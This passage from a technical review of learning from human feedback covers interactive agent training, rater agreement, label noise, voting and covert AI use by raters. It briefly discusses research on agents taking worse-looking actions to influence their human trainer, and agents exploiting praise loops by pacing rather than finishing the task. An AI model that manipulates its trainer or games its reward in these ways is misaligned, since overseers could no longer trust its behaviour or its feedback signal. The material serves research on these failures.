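Knox and colleagues offer two explanations for the harm. The extra labels may have concerned mediocre and bad placements when the agent needed help telling the best few apart, or frustrated trainers may have judged less carefully. Scoring the placements from all groups with one fixed rule would help separate these explanations, because it would remove differences in how well people judged.

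Knox and colleagues conclude that when a person trains an agent, influencing the trainer is a reason, separate from exploration, for the agent to take an action that looks worse. Suppose the hospital robot takes a wrong turn to make a distracted porter look up. The robot isn't exploiting, because its own estimates favour another route. It isn't quite exploring either, because the purpose is to change what the porter does, not to learn about the turn. The conclusion holds even if their own method of influencing trainers worked poorly.

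One could keep the two categories by treating the porter as part of the environment and future feedback as valuable. The wrong turn would then count as exploitation. But the agent would need a model of how its actions affect the porter, and Knox and colleagues limit their claim to agents whose value estimates include no such model. They also warn that an agent able to manipulate its trainer should not always do so, because giving more feedback takes the trainer more effort.

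### What the screen shows the trainer

An agent can also seek feedback openly by showing the trainer how it is doing. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013), 51 people trained Tetris agents over the internet, as often as they liked for a week. One group saw only the game. Another also saw a bar chart of the agent's uncertainty about each placement, and a third saw a chart of the lines it had cleared in each game.

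The uncertainty score measured how unfamiliar a situation was. It was a weighted average of the distances from the current situation to the three most similar ones that had already received feedback:

uncertainty = 0.55 d₁ + 0.30 d₂ + 0.15 d₃

where d₁ is the distance to the most similar one. Li and colleagues hoped that the chart would direct feedback to where the agent needed it most.

| Chart | People | Feedback compared with no chart | Training time compared with no chart | Lines per game after training |
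|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | – | – | 926.5 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 390% more | 128% more | 645.1 |
| Lines cleared | 16 | 165% more | 220% more | 1,241.8 |

Both charts clearly increased feedback. The differences in how well the agents played were large but not statistically significant, so the agents' ranking could be due to chance. Still, the uncertainty chart produced by far the most feedback, and there was no sign that it produced better agents.

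Li and colleagues suspect that people tried to improve whatever the chart measured. Under the formula, any feedback in a nearby situation lowers the uncertainty shown on the chart, even if the feedback is wrong. People who saw the uncertainty chart spread their feedback over a wider range of situations, including many boards with a tall stack in the middle, where feedback probably helped little. Those who gave more focused feedback trained better agents. A better measure of uncertainty might help, but trainers would still need a reason to care about giving correct feedback as well as lowering the uncertainty.

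In the museum study, all participants saw the agent's past and current scores, and some also saw a leaderboard of the family members or friends who were training agents in the same room. The study did not test the uncertainty chart. Three analyses of its data differ on the leaderboard's effect. Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015), in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, found that people gave slightly more feedback with the leaderboard, but their agents did not perform significantly better. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, found that the agents did perform significantly better, especially those of the best trainers. The 2020 article also reports better agents, but no significant difference in feedback. It compared agents within groups based on the level they reached, which is itself a result of training, so the simpler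 2015 comparison deserves more weight, and the leaderboard's effect was probably small.

### Teaching an agent that explores

Random exploration can make an agent harder to understand and unpleasant to supervise, because some of its actions do not reflect what it has learnt. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025), trainers were typically stressed by jittery movements and by unexpected behaviour that they had to react to instantly. They found an agent without random variation in its actions less stressful, although its learning method also differed in other ways. Random exploration may not harm the final result. *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024) found no significant difference in final reward between robots that explored at random and robots that always took the action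 that looked best.

*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studied 305 people who knew when their learner was exploring. They trained a cartoon dog on a row of four tiles with its home at the right-hand end. One step in ten was random, and on those steps a squirrel appeared on the side the dog would run to. People rewarded or punished each step with a slider from −1 to 1, and had 40 steps to teach the dog to head home from every tile.

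The dog always started next to its home, so if the trainer praised it for going in, it would start again on the same tile and never learn what to do on the others. The best strategy is to first discourage the dog from going home, or reward it for walking away, until it reaches the far end. The trainer then has to undo that training and teach the dog to go right on every tile. A computer-optimised teacher always succeeded and needed 11 steps on average. People succeeded with 28% to 56% of the dogs, depending on how the dog learnt, and needed 17 to 19 steps when they succeeded.

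They did best with a dog that considered only the immediate reward. Most of the dogs used Q-learning, a standard method that updates the value of a step as follows:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + γ × best value at the next tile)

Here α is the learning rate, 0.9 in this study, and γ is the weight on later rewards. Suppose a step starts with a value of zero and leads to a tile where the best action is worth 0.9, and the trainer punishes the step with −0.5. With γ = 0, its new value is −0.45. With γ = 0.9, it is 0.9 × (−0.5 + 0.81) = 0.28, so the step's value rises despite the punishment. People successfully trained 56% of the dogs at γ = 0 and 28% at γ = 0.9.

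Chuang and colleagues prove that an ideal teacher needs the same number of steps to train each of these dogs, and conclude that people expect a short-sighted learner. But the proof allows rewards of any size, while people could only give rewards between −1 and 1. This limit makes it harder to reverse an early mistake with a far-sighted dog, so people's expectations may not explain the whole gap.

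All 305 people could see how each slider position would change the dog's preferences. In an earlier version of *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared people with and without this preview in a sample of 749. The preview did not improve the success rate and only slightly reduced the number of steps in successful sessions. Neither version included dogs whose random moves were unmarked, so it is unclear how much the squirrel helped.

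The earlier version also tested whether the order of people's feedback mattered. For each person, Chuang and colleagues simulated 1,000 dogs that received the same feedback for each action on each tile, but in random order. None learnt the task. If people had always given the same reward for the same action on the same tile, shuffling would have changed nothing, so the teaching worked only because people changed their feedback as the dog learnt. Order may matter less in other tasks, since this one requires trainers to reverse their feedback partway through.

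## Measuring and repairing errors in human labels

Raters sometimes pick the worse of two answers, and there is usually no answer key to show how often. But developers can measure rater agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label, and use a short formula to roughly estimate from it how often each rater is right.

### From agreement to accuracy

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), paid raters chose the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and they agreed with each other on 72% of the comparisons in the training data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced the training labels and 77.3% among a separate group who produced none. In Anthropic's work on an early assistant, *Training a Helpful and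 Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022), researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

In newer datasets, how often annotators agree depends on what they are asked. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, students agreed 70% of the time about which answer was more helpful and 86% of the time about which was less harmful. *TaP* (2025), a preference dataset, reports nearly 80% agreement among people on 300 comparisons.

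If each of two raters is right with probability p, and they make mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives

p = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

| Labels | Agreement | Implied accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Stiennon and colleagues | 72% | 83% |
| InstructGPT, training raters | 72.6% | 84% |
| InstructGPT, separate group | 77.3% | 87% |
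| Anthropic's assistant, Bai and colleagues | 63% | 75% |
| Helpfulness, *RMB* | 70% | 82% |
| Harmlessness, *RMB* | 86% | 92% |
| *TaP* | nearly 80% | 89% |

The formula assumes both raters are equally accurate, which is doubtful when one is a researcher and the other a crowdworker. If Anthropic's researchers were right 84% of the time, 63% agreement would mean the crowdworkers were right only 69% of the time. But researchers are not always more consistent than the raters they hire. On one set of summaries, OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the paid raters 77% of the time.

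The formula also assumes that every comparison has one right answer, so it underestimates accuracy when raters want different things. Suppose 70% of raters like short answers, 30% like long ones, and every label correctly records what the rater wanted. Two raters will agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time, and the formula will give an accuracy of 70% instead of 100%. The formula overestimates accuracy when raters share a mistake. If one answer in five contains a false claim that nobody checks, raters who mark every answer as accurate will agree 100% of the time but be right only 80% of the time.

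### When filtering produces the agreement

When a dataset records the strength of a preference, researchers usually measure agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. If raters pick each of two answers half the time, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.46. A weighted version counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

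In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five people score each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The weighted kappa was 0.489. They then kept the three most similar scores for each pair and dropped the pair if even those three were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average score rounded to zero raised it to 0.878. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also kept the three most similar scores and reported a kappa of 0.890 for over 40,000 pairs.

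These filtered figures are weak evidence of the raters' reliability. The possible scores are −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, so if five people score a pair, at least three must prefer the same answer, and those three scores can differ by at most two points. The rule therefore never drops a pair with five scores. Five people who scored at random would pass on every pair and still reach a filtered kappa above 0.8. The raw figure of 0.489 shows that the real raters did much better than chance, and is the better measure of their reliability.

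### Slips and differences of taste

A slip is a mistake that the same person would probably not repeat, such as pressing the wrong key or overlooking a sentence. Pure inattention seems to be rare among carefully recruited raters. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) sometimes replaced one of two answers with an answer to a different question, and crowdworkers rated the misplaced answer lower over 97% of the time.

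Raters make more slips when the choice is close. In the study by Stiennon and colleagues, agreement ranged from about 65% when the least proficient raters compared two summaries by the same trained policy to about 85% when the best raters made easy comparisons. Researchers who discussed their comparisons with each other agreed about 95% of the time. Discussion probably helped them notice details they had missed, though some may simply have given in.

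Asking the same person twice helps separate mistakes from differences in taste, since a stable taste should produce the same answer both times. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined people in PRISM, a public dataset, who had scored answers to similar prompts. The median rater gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts. Answers to similar prompts can deserve different scores, so this overstates the number of mistakes, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that each rater scores answers by a fixed reward.

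Much disagreement between raters comes from differing preferences or ambiguous prompts rather than mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed on which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other, not counting cases with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers read a sample of the disputed pairs and recorded the likely causes, often several per pair. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other, compared with 14% and 24% for factual errors or broken output. Some prompts were ambiguous. For example, when asked to "pretend" to be a database server, one model described itself as a server and another imitated the server's command line.

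The researchers inferred these causes from the answers, without asking the raters, and did not always agree on them. Still, over 75% of the disagreements between raters involved matters such as length, complexity or a vague prompt, on which reasonable people can differ. A developer who treats all these disagreements as noise will try to correct labels that accurately reflect what the raters wanted.

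Asking raters about each quality separately can reduce disagreement. When raters must choose the better answer overall, one may put helpfulness first and another safety. *Safe RLHF* (2023) compared a single overall question with separate questions about the two. Agreement was 61.65% on the overall question, 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. With separate labels, the developer still has to decide how much each quality matters, but makes that decision openly and can change it without collecting new labels.

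### Shared biases and tasks that are too hard

Raters can also make the same mistake because the same feature of an answer misleads them. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make language models answer either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers marked the errors in the answers, and the researchers checked 300 examples of each type of error themselves. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They also found more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers knew the hypothesis, which may have biased their checks.

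A bad first impression can affect unrelated judgements. In the same study, crowdworkers marked answers to the wrong question as less factually accurate, although they were told to judge facts regardless of the question. Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores (0.68), but the correlation alone does not show whether a confident tone raised the scores or better answers sounded more confident.

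Longer answers can similarly look more helpful than they are, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists this among the common errors in preference data. Some people really do want more detail, so a developer has to find out whether raters would still prefer the longer answer after checking that the extra text was correct and useful. Raters also share a bias towards flattery, and Hosking and colleagues cite research showing that optimising models for people's preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for it.

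The order in which raters see the answers may also affect their choices. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second answers, so the gap doesn't necessarily show bias. Randomising the order easily removes this problem, but there is no similarly simple way to remove a preference for confident answers.

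Some errors arise because raters lack the knowledge or time to judge. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Hosking and colleagues measured 0.94 on whether an answer refused a request, which a rater can see at once, and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, which may take a search to establish. In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers judged how well AI assistants supported users' agency, or control over their own decisions. Individual workers agreed only weakly with the average of the others, scoring 0.32 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers reread cases where people and an AI judge had disagreed, they mostly sided with the AI judge. They suspect that the workers knew too little about the subject or spent too little time on it.

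More careful raters may still make errors if the task exceeds what they know. *HelpSteer3-Preference* therefore used people with relevant degrees for scientific questions and people with software engineering experience for code. Both groups could search the internet to check claims but could not use AI tools.

### Raters who secretly use AI

Some raters hand their work to a chatbot. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reported that several contractors who helped improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for this. One contractor said the practice was common and that reviewers had caught "tons" of people in a group of thousands. Internal instructions told reviewers to look at a contractor's overall pattern of work and not to rely on AI detection tools, because those tools are unreliable.

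The best measurement of how often online workers covertly use AI comes from academic research tasks. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with their records on Prolific, where many preference studies find raters. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once, but it contributed to only 1.0% of their 712,930 submissions. The top 5% of workers produced 64% of the assisted submissions. More than half of the assisted submissions included choices, ratings or other short fixed answers, the kind RLHF mostly collects. Prolific's optional AI detector screens only open-ended questions.

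The true rate could be higher, because most of the workers also used other AI services that the study did not cover. But weekly ChatGPT users may rely on AI more than other workers do. Almost no workers lost pay for using AI. Requesters approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 with a known payment decision where the researchers confirmed that the instructions prohibited AI.

How often participants use AI to write their answers depends heavily on the platform and the task. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey with written answers in the summer of 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected it in fewer than 10% of participants on Prolific and more than 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes studies in which up to 45%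 of submissions contained answers evidently written with AI. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 44% of whom had seen at least some AI use in their crowdsourced data. That figure doesn't measure the share of answers affected.

Covert AI use is a particular problem because it can raise agreement between raters. In *TaP*, AI models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. If two of three raters paste the same comparison into a chatbot, they will probably give the same answer and outvote the third rater, who read it themselves.

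### Screening raters and checking their work

A screening test removes people who are careless or do not understand the task. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for language models, applicants had to pick the better response in at least nine of ten easy pairs. Someone guessing at random would pass about 1% of the time. But people who pass may still judge hard pairs badly or prefer answers that sound confident. InstructGPT raters who had passed a screening test agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for a group that had taken no test, though the test may have improved the labels in other ways.

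Developers can mix gold questions, which have known answers, into the real work to catch raters whose attention lapses later. Hosking and colleagues' misplaced answers served as gold questions, and the raters who nearly always passed them still missed factual errors. A gold question can also test whether raters catch such errors if it includes a fluent answer that contains one. Somebody has to find that error first, and the method works only where the developer already knows the right answer.

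Stiennon and colleagues trained raters on shared examples and sometimes told them immediately which summary the researchers preferred and why. Such training reduces misunderstandings, but it also teaches raters to share the researchers' tastes. Later, 10–20% of each rater's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers track agreement and discuss disputed cases. Most batches also included comparisons between an early model's summaries and human-written ones. A change in how often raters preferred the human summaries would have suggested that their standards were drifting, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

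A second person can review the labels. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which supplied the scores behind the later preference dataset, put every label through at least two human reviews, and agreement on helpfulness, measured by kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.706. Agreement rises when reviewers correct mistakes, but also when they impose a uniform way of scoring.

None of these checks helps much if the person who passed the test is not the one doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in accounts on rating platforms, including Prolific. Skilled raters also do not always try to answer well. A contractor who had worked on models for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes answered at random or chose the worst output on purpose.

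### Repeated labels and majority votes

When raters make independent mistakes, a majority vote is more reliable than a single label. If each of three raters is right 70% of the time, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78%

If raters are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote of five is right 84% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues tested voting on real labels. Single raters agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority of three agreed with them 77% of the time. The simple model fits this result well, since it predicts 78% agreement for the majority if everyone, including the researchers, was right 83% of the time and made independent mistakes. The test could not detect mistakes that raters and researchers shared.

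Voting cannot remove a mistake that most raters make. For example, each rater might be right 80% of the time on ordinary pairs, but only 40% of the time on the one pair in five where the worse answer sounds more confident.

| Raters per pair | Majority right on ordinary pairs | Majority right on misleading pairs | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 72% |
| 3 | 90% | 35% | 79% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% | 82% |
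| 11 | 99% | 25% | 84% |
| 101 | 100% | 2% | 80% |

More votes bring the result closer to what most raters would say, even when most raters are wrong. Beyond a certain number, additional raters in this example make the labels worse overall, because they barely improve the labels on ordinary pairs and make errors more likely on pairs that most raters get wrong.

A reward model also averages out raters' slips, because it learns from many similar comparisons. If 80% of people prefer one answer to another and raters press the wrong key one time in five, 68% of the labels (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) still favour that answer. The reward model will underestimate how much better the answer is, but with enough labels it will rank the two answers correctly. Averaging doesn't remove a preference for confident answers, because the reward model can learn to recognise confidence and reward it.

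Majority voting also hides minority preferences. If 60% of people prefer short answers, the short answer wins a three-person vote 65% of the time and a 101-person vote about 98% of the time. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier research showing that majority voting can under-represent some social groups and carry the imbalance into the trained model.

Keeping every individual label did not avoid this problem when Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested it. A reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula to all the labels should score disputed answers about equally, but the models they tested predicted differences in reward for disputed pairs similar to those for pairs on which raters agreed. They then trained a model to predict a range of possible rewards for each answer. It was better at telling disputed pairs from agreed ones, so a developer could use it to find prompts where the assistant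 should ask what the user wants.

### Modelling each rater

A simple vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. With enough shared comparisons, a developer can estimate each person's accuracy without knowing any right answers. Suppose Ann and Ben agree 74% of the time, Ann and Cal 58%, and Ben and Cal 56%. Let a be twice a rater's accuracy minus one, so that a is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. If mistakes are independent, two raters' values of a multiply to give twice their agreement minus one. Therefore:

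a(Ann) × a(Ben) = 0.48

a(Ann) × a(Cal) = 0.16

a(Ben) × a(Cal) = 0.12

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives a(Ann)² = 0.64, so Ann is right 90% of the time, Ben 80% and Cal 60%. A simple majority vote would be right 88% of the time, which is worse than Ann alone. The best rule weights each person's vote by ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is their probability of being right. The weights are 2.2 for Ann, 1.4 for Ben and 0.4 for Cal, so Ann outvotes the other two combined.

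The same method can also use a saboteur's votes. Someone who reliably picks the worse answer disagrees with everybody else, so the method gives them a negative weight and counts each vote as evidence for the other answer. But it can't distinguish someone who sabotages only occasionally from someone who is careless.

These estimates need raters who have judged many of the same items. About 1,000 people labelled *HelpSteer2*, and few of them had many items in common. The method also counts agreement as accuracy. If Ben and Cal both prefer confident answers and Ann checks the facts, Ann will look unreliable. The method can also underrate a rater who belongs to a minority, or overrate three raters who use the same chatbot.

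### Allowing for wrong labels during training

Developers can also make the reward model less sensitive to wrong labels without correcting the labels themselves. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that A is better than B keeps rising as the gap between their rewards grows, so training on a single pair labeled "A is better" would widen the gap without limit. Label smoothing replaces that certain label with a probability, such as a 90% chance that A is better. The loss for that pair is then lowest at a gap of ln(0.9 / 0.1) ≈ 2.2, so a wrong label distorts the learned rewards less.

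Another option is to include mistakes in the formula. When Christiano and colleagues trained Atari agents in 2017, they assumed that people answered at random 10% of the time. The predicted chance of any label then never falls below 5%, however large the predicted difference in reward, so a few absurd labels cannot drastically change the model's scores. Both methods assume roughly the same error rate everywhere. They make the reward model follow a shared bias less strongly, but they do not identify the bias's direction.

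Filtering removes labels that look wrong. Researchers have mostly developed it with simulated robots, where a program that knows the true reward can provide the labels and make mistakes on demand. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) includes simulated raters that reverse a fixed share of their answers, choose more randomly when two behaviours are close in quality, or give too much weight to the end of a clip.

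*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) uses the reward model to find mistaken labels. It trains the model on labels that are plausible under its current predictions, reverses those that are almost impossible under them, and sets the rest aside. Early in training, when the predictions are still poor, it keeps labels that differ more from them. Its successor *TREND* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains three reward models side by side. Each model selects the labels that best fit its predictions, and another model learns from them, so that a model is less likely to reinforce its own errors. *TREND* also uses a few demonstrations to help the agent start with sensible behaviour.

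Such filters are well suited to labels that a program has reversed at random, because most of the other labels contradict them. Real raters' errors are harder to filter out. Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering generally made their reward model less accurate. Including labels that raters had marked as less certain was better than omitting them, and leaving out raters with poor agreement did not help. This makes sense if most doubtful labels are right, since even a label that is right 70% of the time carries some information.

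Filters can also hinder exploration. Suppose the hospital robot's reward model has learnt only from days when the courtyard gate was open, and predicts a 98% chance that a rater will prefer the courtyard to the corridor. On the first day the gate is locked, the porter prefers the corridor. The model gave that preference only a 2% chance, so a strict filter discards the label as a mistake. If the filter also discards later labels like it, the model never learns about the gate. Reward models predict labels worst for newly discovered behaviour, and a label's low predicted probability alone isn't enough to distinguish a rater's mistake from something the model has yet to learn.

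## Combining human signals with the agent's own trial and error

An agent that also learns from its own results can check a doubtful label against them. Suppose the porter keeps marking the courtyard "wrong", but the robot has recorded that going that way saves 1.6 minutes per trip. What the robot does next depends on how it uses the porter's signal. The signal can replace the reward, add to it, influence only the choice of action, adjust the current policy or direct exploration. The porter can also take the controls. These designs differ in whether the robot can eventually do better than the porter.

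### Feedback instead of reward

TAMER, the method Knox and Stone used to train their Tetris agents, ignores any reward from the environment. At every step, the agent does the following:

1. It predicts how strongly the trainer would approve of each possible action.
2. It takes the action with the highest prediction.
3. If the trainer responds, it moves its prediction for that action part of the way towards the response.
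4. If the trainer does not respond, it leaves its predictions unchanged.

Suppose the robot predicts 0.4 for the corridor and 0.3 for the courtyard, and moves a fifth of the way each time. If the porter responds to a corridor trip with −1, the new prediction is

0.4 + 0.2 × (−1 − 0.4) = 0.12

and the robot tries the courtyard next. If the porter had said nothing, it would have stayed in the corridor. Exploration under TAMER thus depends on punishment.

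TAMER predicts only the trainer's immediate approval, so the trainer has to think ahead for the agent. The agent learns quickly, but it depends on the trainer's judgement. Most of Knox and Stone's nine Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent further. The TAMER agents cleared an average of 65.9 lines in their third game. A genetic algorithm learnt almost nothing in its first 500 games but cleared 586,103 lines per game after 3,000. In Mountain Car, where a weak car must climb out of a valley, TAMER agents did better than a well-tuned standard learner for the first five attempts and about the same after that.

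### Feedback added to reward

Reward shaping adds the trainer's feedback to the environment's reward:

total reward = environment's reward + weight × feedback

Adding the trainer's feedback to the reward helps when the environment rewards the agent only at the end of a long task, because the trainer can encourage it along the way. But somebody has to decide how much reward a "right" adds. If the robot's reward is minus the trip time in minutes and a "right" adds 1, the porter's approval of the corridor cannot outweigh the 1.6 minutes that the courtyard saves. If it adds 10, approval outweighs any saving. In *Policy Shaping*, Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013) tried values from 1 to 1,000 in two small video games and settled on 100 for one game and 1 for the other.

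Added rewards can also change which behaviour is best. They are harmless if each one equals the change in a fixed score for the agent's situation, such as its closeness to the ward. An agent that walks in a circle then gains nothing, because it ends with the score it started with. People, however, praise good steps more than they punish bad ones, so an agent can collect praise by walking in circles.

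In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied these praise loops with human feedback as the only reward. In one task, a simulated robot had to reach a goal 19 moves away. Suppose a trainer gives +1 for every move towards the goal and −0.5 for every move away. The robot can walk straight to the goal, which ends the task, or step forwards and backwards forever. The value of each plan depends on γ, the weight on later rewards.

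| γ | Value of walking to the goal | Value of pacing forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.99 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

At γ = 0.99 the robot gets a higher return by pacing, even though the trainer rewarded every step correctly. If the trainer had punished as strongly as they praised, pacing would return only 0.5.

Knox and Stone randomly assigned online workers to robots with different values of γ. Of the 42 workers whose data they kept, 35 gave feedback containing at least one praise loop, which would have kept a robot that gave full weight to later rewards (γ = 1) from ever reaching the goal. The robots did worse as γ rose. When Knox and Stone used feedback from 19 Mountain Car trainers in the same way, all 19 agents performed as badly as possible at γ = 1. Those trainers had no chance to adapt to higher values of γ because they had originally taught agents that considered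 only immediate approval. The online workers did have that chance, and most still created loops. Adding a second source of reward does not necessarily prevent loops. In one of Griffith and colleagues' games, a shaped agent moved back and forth between two squares until a ghost approached.

A small γ avoids praise loops, but then the trainer has to teach every step. Knox and Stone avoided the loops another way, by sending the robot back to the start when it reached the goal and letting it keep collecting reward. Reaching the goal no longer cut off the praise, and robots with γ = 0.99 succeeded at least as often as the others. Of the 19 that learnt the task, 18 also reached the goal from all ten test positions off the usual path, so they had learnt more than a sequence of moves. When Knox and Stone blocked that path, 9 of the 19 found a way round, compared with 1 of 14 robots with γ = 0.9 and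 none with a lower γ.

This remedy worked because the robot could recalculate the value of every square many times between moves, which is impossible in a large environment. Robots that mostly updated nearby squares needed a median of 250 moves to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for robots that updated every square. The slower robots stayed near squares where they had already received praise, because unvisited squares kept their starting value of zero and so looked worse.

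### Feedback that changes only the choice of action

A trainer can influence an agent's actions without changing the rewards it learns from. In action biasing, the agent adds a bonus for past approval when it chooses an action, but learns the action's value from the environment's reward alone. Suppose the robot's first courtyard trip took 10 minutes because of the locked gate, so it values the courtyard at −10 and the corridor at −6. If the porter's approval adds 5 to the courtyard, the robot compares −5 with −6 and tries the courtyard again. Repeated trips bring its estimate closer to the true average of −4.4. The bonus fades when the porter stops giving feedback, but by then the robot's own estimate may favor the courtyard.

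In control sharing, the agent has some probability of taking the action the trainer has approved of most, and otherwise follows its own policy. That probability rises with each piece of feedback and then decays. According to Griffith and colleagues, earlier work compared eight ways of combining feedback with reward, and control sharing was one of the two that consistently did best. But both methods need hand-tuned numbers for how fast the trainer's influence grows and fades, and the right numbers depend on how long the agent takes to learn the task.

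Griffith and colleagues' own method, Advise, treats each label as evidence about which action is best. It assumes that every state has exactly one best action, that the trainer knows it, and that each label is correct with probability C, called the consistency. Let Δ(a) be the number of "right" labels for action a minus the number of "wrong" ones. The human policy gives action a the weight

C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

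and the agent rescales the weights so that they sum to one. For example, suppose the courtyard has two more "right" than "wrong" labels and the corridor has none of either. With C = 0.8, the courtyard's weight is 0.8² = 0.64 and the corridor's is 0.2² = 0.04, so the human policy gives the courtyard 0.64 / 0.68 = 0.94. With C = 0.55, it gives the courtyard only 0.60.

The agent then multiplies this policy by its own, which states how likely each action is to be best given the rewards so far. If the robot's own policy is 0.3 for the courtyard and 0.7 for the corridor, the combined probability of the courtyard at C = 0.8 is

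(0.3 × 0.94) / (0.3 × 0.94 + 0.7 × 0.06) = 0.87

At C = 0.55, the probability of choosing the courtyard is 0.39, so the robot will usually take the corridor despite the porter's labels. For the human policy to give the courtyard a probability of 0.94 at this consistency, the courtyard would need 14 more "right" labels than "wrong" ones. Since "right" labels outnumber "wrong" ones by only 10 in 100, that would take about 140 labels on average, compared with three or four at C = 0.8.

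The robot's experience can outweigh the trainer's feedback. If the robot becomes 99% sure that the corridor is better, the same two labels at C = 0.8 raise the courtyard's probability to only 14%. But experience can only correct occasional mistakes this way. At C = 0.8, every further "right" label multiplies the odds in the courtyard's favour by four, so ten of them multiply the odds by about a million. If the porter believes in the wrong route and repeats it ten times, Advise treats the labels as ten independent pieces of evidence, although they amount to only one.

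Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program supplying the labels. The scores compare total reward over 300 games with that of an agent that received no labels. Zero means the labels made no difference, and a negative score means they reduced the total reward. Each cell gives the Pac-Man score first and the Frogger score second.

| Method | Every action labelled, all correct | Every action labelled, 55% correct | 10% of actions labelled, all correct | 50% of actions labelled, 80% correct |
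|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | −0.47 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.05 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | −2.87 / −0.32 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −0.18 / 0.01 |
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.22 |

*Policy Shaping* contradicts itself about the two middle columns. Its table lists the settings for rare labels under the heading for inconsistent labels, and vice versa. The order here follows the paper's text, which gives the collapse of control sharing as an example of the effect of inconsistent labels.

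Advise had the best score in six of the eight tests and never did noticeable harm. But the tests suited it, because the labels contained only random errors and Advise was given their true consistency, while Griffith and colleagues had tuned the other methods for perfect labels and did not retune them. When the true consistency was 0.8 but Advise was set to 0.55, the agent learnt little faster than one without labels. Setting it to 1.0 sped up learning in these games, although Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimates can lead to a worse policy, especially when labels are rare. In a larger Frogger game with 33,360 states, Advise still helped, while the other methods made almost no difference with their old settings.

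### Feedback relative to what the agent already does

TAMER and Advise both assume that an action deserves the same feedback whenever it occurs. Feedback from trainers who judge by progress breaks this assumption. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, argue that such feedback is close to a standard quantity in reinforcement learning, the advantage:

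advantage of an action = its value − the average value of what the current policy does

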